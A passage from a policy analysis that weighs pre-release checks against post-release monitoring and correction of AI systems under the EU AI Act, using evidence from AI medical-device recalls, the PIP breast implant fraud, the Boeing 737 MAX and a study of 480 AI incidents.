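The larger figure seems to support lighter checks and better monitoring. But Grennan and Town also found that European hospitals had learned almost nothing about the quality of stents from using them, because nobody systematically linked each stent to the patient's outcome. Without that data, releasing products earlier only exposes more people to uncertain quality. The estimates also depend on an economic model of one type of product and concern how well stents work rather than basic safety.

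### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list to recall records in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), some several times, for a total of 182 recalls. Of these recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all devices cleared through the FDA's usual procedure.

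Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for manufacturer type, medical specialty and clearance period. This suggests that better testing could have found some faults before release. Correction was also often slow. At the end of the study, 108 recalls were still open, 20 of them after more than three years. The faulty devices in an open recall may no longer be in use, however, because the FDA closes a recall only once it is satisfied with the manufacturer's efforts.

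Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a weaker link. They studied 903 devices up to August 2024, and manufacturers had recalled 43 of them.

| Clinical study of the device | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 2.6% |
| None | 218 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 7.2% |

Much of this threefold difference disappeared once they accounted for other characteristics. For a typical device with no reported problems, they estimate a 3.7% chance of a recall within a year with a clinical study and 4.9% without one. Missing information was associated with a 39% higher risk, but the plausible range runs from 16% lower to about three and a half times as high, so the data are compatible with no effect.

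Ren and colleagues also adjusted for problems that users and manufacturers reported after release. If poor testing causes those problems and they lead to recalls, this adjustment hides part of the effect of poor testing on recalls.

Neither study settles the question. They draw on largely the same devices, so the second does not independently confirm the first, and neither randomly assigned devices to more or less testing. Most of the devices are used in radiology, where *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* found that recalls are more common anyway. Lee and colleagues also found that listed companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. They suggest that investors may push these companies to release products too soon, but listed companies may simply have more devices in use and better systems for noticing faults.

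Changes made after approval carry risks too. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* found that one additional approved change per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall. Some of those changes may have been attempts to fix devices that already had problems, but the finding is still a reason to test updates as well as first versions.

### The PIP breast implants

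Two disasters show how checks and corrections can fail together. In one, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved the company's quality system and visited the factory eight times in ten years, always by appointment. PIP hid the silicone before the visits.

French authorities uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had reported unusual numbers of ruptured implants. By then, some 300,000 women worldwide had the implants. Correcting the problem meant another operation, and the manufacturer became insolvent, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) recounts. Shavell describes this situation, in which the company responsible cannot pay.

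Some of the women sued TÜV Rheinland instead. The EU's highest court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, according to Irish Legal News' *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity*. But the notified body did have to act on evidence that a device might not comply. National courts had already disagreed, with a French court holding TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013 and German courts rejecting such claims, according to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*.

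EU law now requires notified bodies to visit makers of higher-risk medical devices unannounced at least once every five years. That should make a fraud like PIP's harder. Such visits would not affect the CV tool, because its provider assesses the tool itself, without a notified body.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, had software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down automatically. Boeing told the FAA, the US aviation regulator, that MCAS would move part of the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, and some of the FAA officials who needed to know did not find out. The FAA had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees.

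On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor repeatedly activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later, the FAA told airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In December, the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime.

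On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar failure and killed 157 people. Regulators around the world grounded the model within days, and it did not return to service in the US until late 2020.

The first crash fits the case for strict checks before release, because no correction after release could have saved those 189 people. The second was a failure of correction, because the other 157 would have lived if regulators had grounded the planes in November 2018. The change to MCAS also resembles the update to the CV tool. In both cases, the company changed the software after an earlier assessment, and the new version did not get the scrutiny it needed.

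The PIP implants and the 737 MAX are famous because they went badly wrong. They show how checks can fail but not how often, because the public rarely hears about the implants and aircraft designs that inspectors rejected.

### What a study of 480 AI incidents can establish

The May 2026 study by Mumtaz and colleagues comes closest to testing the AI Act's approach. They selected 480 incidents from 1,365 records as relevant to monitoring and accountability after release. They then used a program to search the reports for keywords that might show compliance with parts of the AI Act, EU data protection law and a voluntary framework from the US standards institute NIST.

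In 77.1% of the incidents, the program found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 requires. In 82.9% of the incidents assessed under Article 73, it found no evidence of a report to the authorities. Only 0.4% of the incidents showed evidence of a data protection impact assessment, which EU law requires before some risky uses of personal data.

These figures do not show how many companies broke the law. Articles 72 and 73 did not yet apply when nearly all of the incidents happened, and they cover only high-risk systems within the Act's scope. Incident reports to authorities are generally confidential, so a company could file a perfect report that no news story mentions. Companies also rarely publish impact assessments. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that missing evidence may reflect poor public records rather than a real failure, but they still describe many of these cases as non-compliant.

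The results also depend heavily on how incidents are coded. The study puts the share of incidents without evidence of monitoring at 77.1% under the AI Act but 90.6% under NIST's framework. Mumtaz and colleagues recommend that future research compare the program's classifications with those of legal experts.

The study covers only failures, so its data cannot show whether checks before release or corrections after it prevent more harm. That comparison would also require information on systems that did not fail, which systems had passed an assessment, and how quickly companies fixed the faults.

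It does support two narrower conclusions. People outside the company usually find the AI failures that become public, and companies often do act in the end. Some form of recall, suspension or removal occurred in 57.5% of the incidents, typically after harm had occurred and under outside pressure. For these publicly known failures, noticing the problem seems to have been a greater obstacle than switching the system off.

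### Which failures each approach can stop

| Type of failure | Checks before release | Monitoring and correction |
|---|---|---|
| Large fault in the first version | Usually find it cheaply | Find it quickly, but after people are harmed |
| Fault affecting one case in 10,000 | Usually miss it | Can find it if someone collects the cases |
| Fault caused by an update | Find it only if the provider tests the update | Work well if the old version is still available |
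| New kinds of users or data | Cover only what the provider foresees | The main protection |
| Small difference between groups | Need a large or carefully designed test | Need combined data by group |
| Immediate or irreversible harm | The main protection | Prevent only a repetition |
| Fault in a shared model | May miss changes the developer makes later | Depend on the developer's warnings |
| Deliberate deception | Need surprise inspections | Need outside reports or whistleblowers |

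### The case for lighter checks and stronger correction

Much of what goes wrong with AI systems happens after release, when providers update them or customers use them in new ways. A long assessment of the first version does little to prevent this. It also costs small companies proportionally more than large ones, and delays products that may be better than what people use now. If a new hiring tool gave a fair chance to ten more older applicants a day than human recruiters do, about 1,800 applicants would miss that chance during a six-month delay.

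The argument for lighter checks before release holds only if stronger correction after release exists. It would be reasonable to give a provider simpler paperwork before release if it were required to collect weekly results by age group from every employer, keep a working earlier version, and warn all users directly. The AI Act does not clearly require any of these now, and several countries lack an authority that could enforce them. Relaxing the checks now and adding the duties later would repeat Europe's experience with stents, which were released early while nobody collected the data.

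### The case for strict checks where rights are at stake

The formula gives equal weight to wrongful rejections prevented by checks and those prevented by quick corrections. Many people would object to that when fundamental rights are involved. If an AI system wrongly leads an authority to refuse someone asylum, a corrected version a month later may come too late for that person. Applicants also did not agree to help a company find faults in its system.

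The reasoning of Shavell and of Kolstad and colleagues implies that rules set in advance should be stricter when victims cannot see the harm.

But strict checks have to examine the right thing. Sending every recruitment tool to a notified body would be expensive, and the PIP case shows that an inspector can approve the paperwork and miss faults in the product. A minimum test would be a better start. The standards could specify how many people from each group the test must include and require providers to repeat it for every update that changes the rankings. That would be much cheaper than an outside audit and would probably have stopped the release of version 4.2.

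The case for an independent check before release is much stronger for systems that can kill someone or lead to a deportation, because their first failure may do the most harm.

### How each depends on the other

Correction after release depends on work the provider does beforehand, including the logs and test results that help trace a fault. If the provider never built a way to restore the old version, it may take a month to remove a fault it found in a day.

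Checks before release also depend on corrections after it, because a check can only cover faults that somebody has thought of. The version 4.2 case gives makers of recruitment software a reason to compare results across age groups before an update, but only if they hear about it. Standards bodies could add this comparison to their tests, and authorities could ask for it when they inspect documentation.

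The EU could also measure how well its checks work by recording which systems later needed correction. Once providers have to register their Annex III systems, the EU's public database will list most of them and show whether a provider has recalled one. If the entries also showed who assessed each system and what the provider had to fix, researchers could compare self-assessed systems with those examined by a notified body. That comparison would need care, because face recognition and recruitment tools fail in different ways. The fairest test would be to send a random sample of recruitment tools to an independent examiner before release, then compare the share that needed correction within two years with the share among other recruitment tools.
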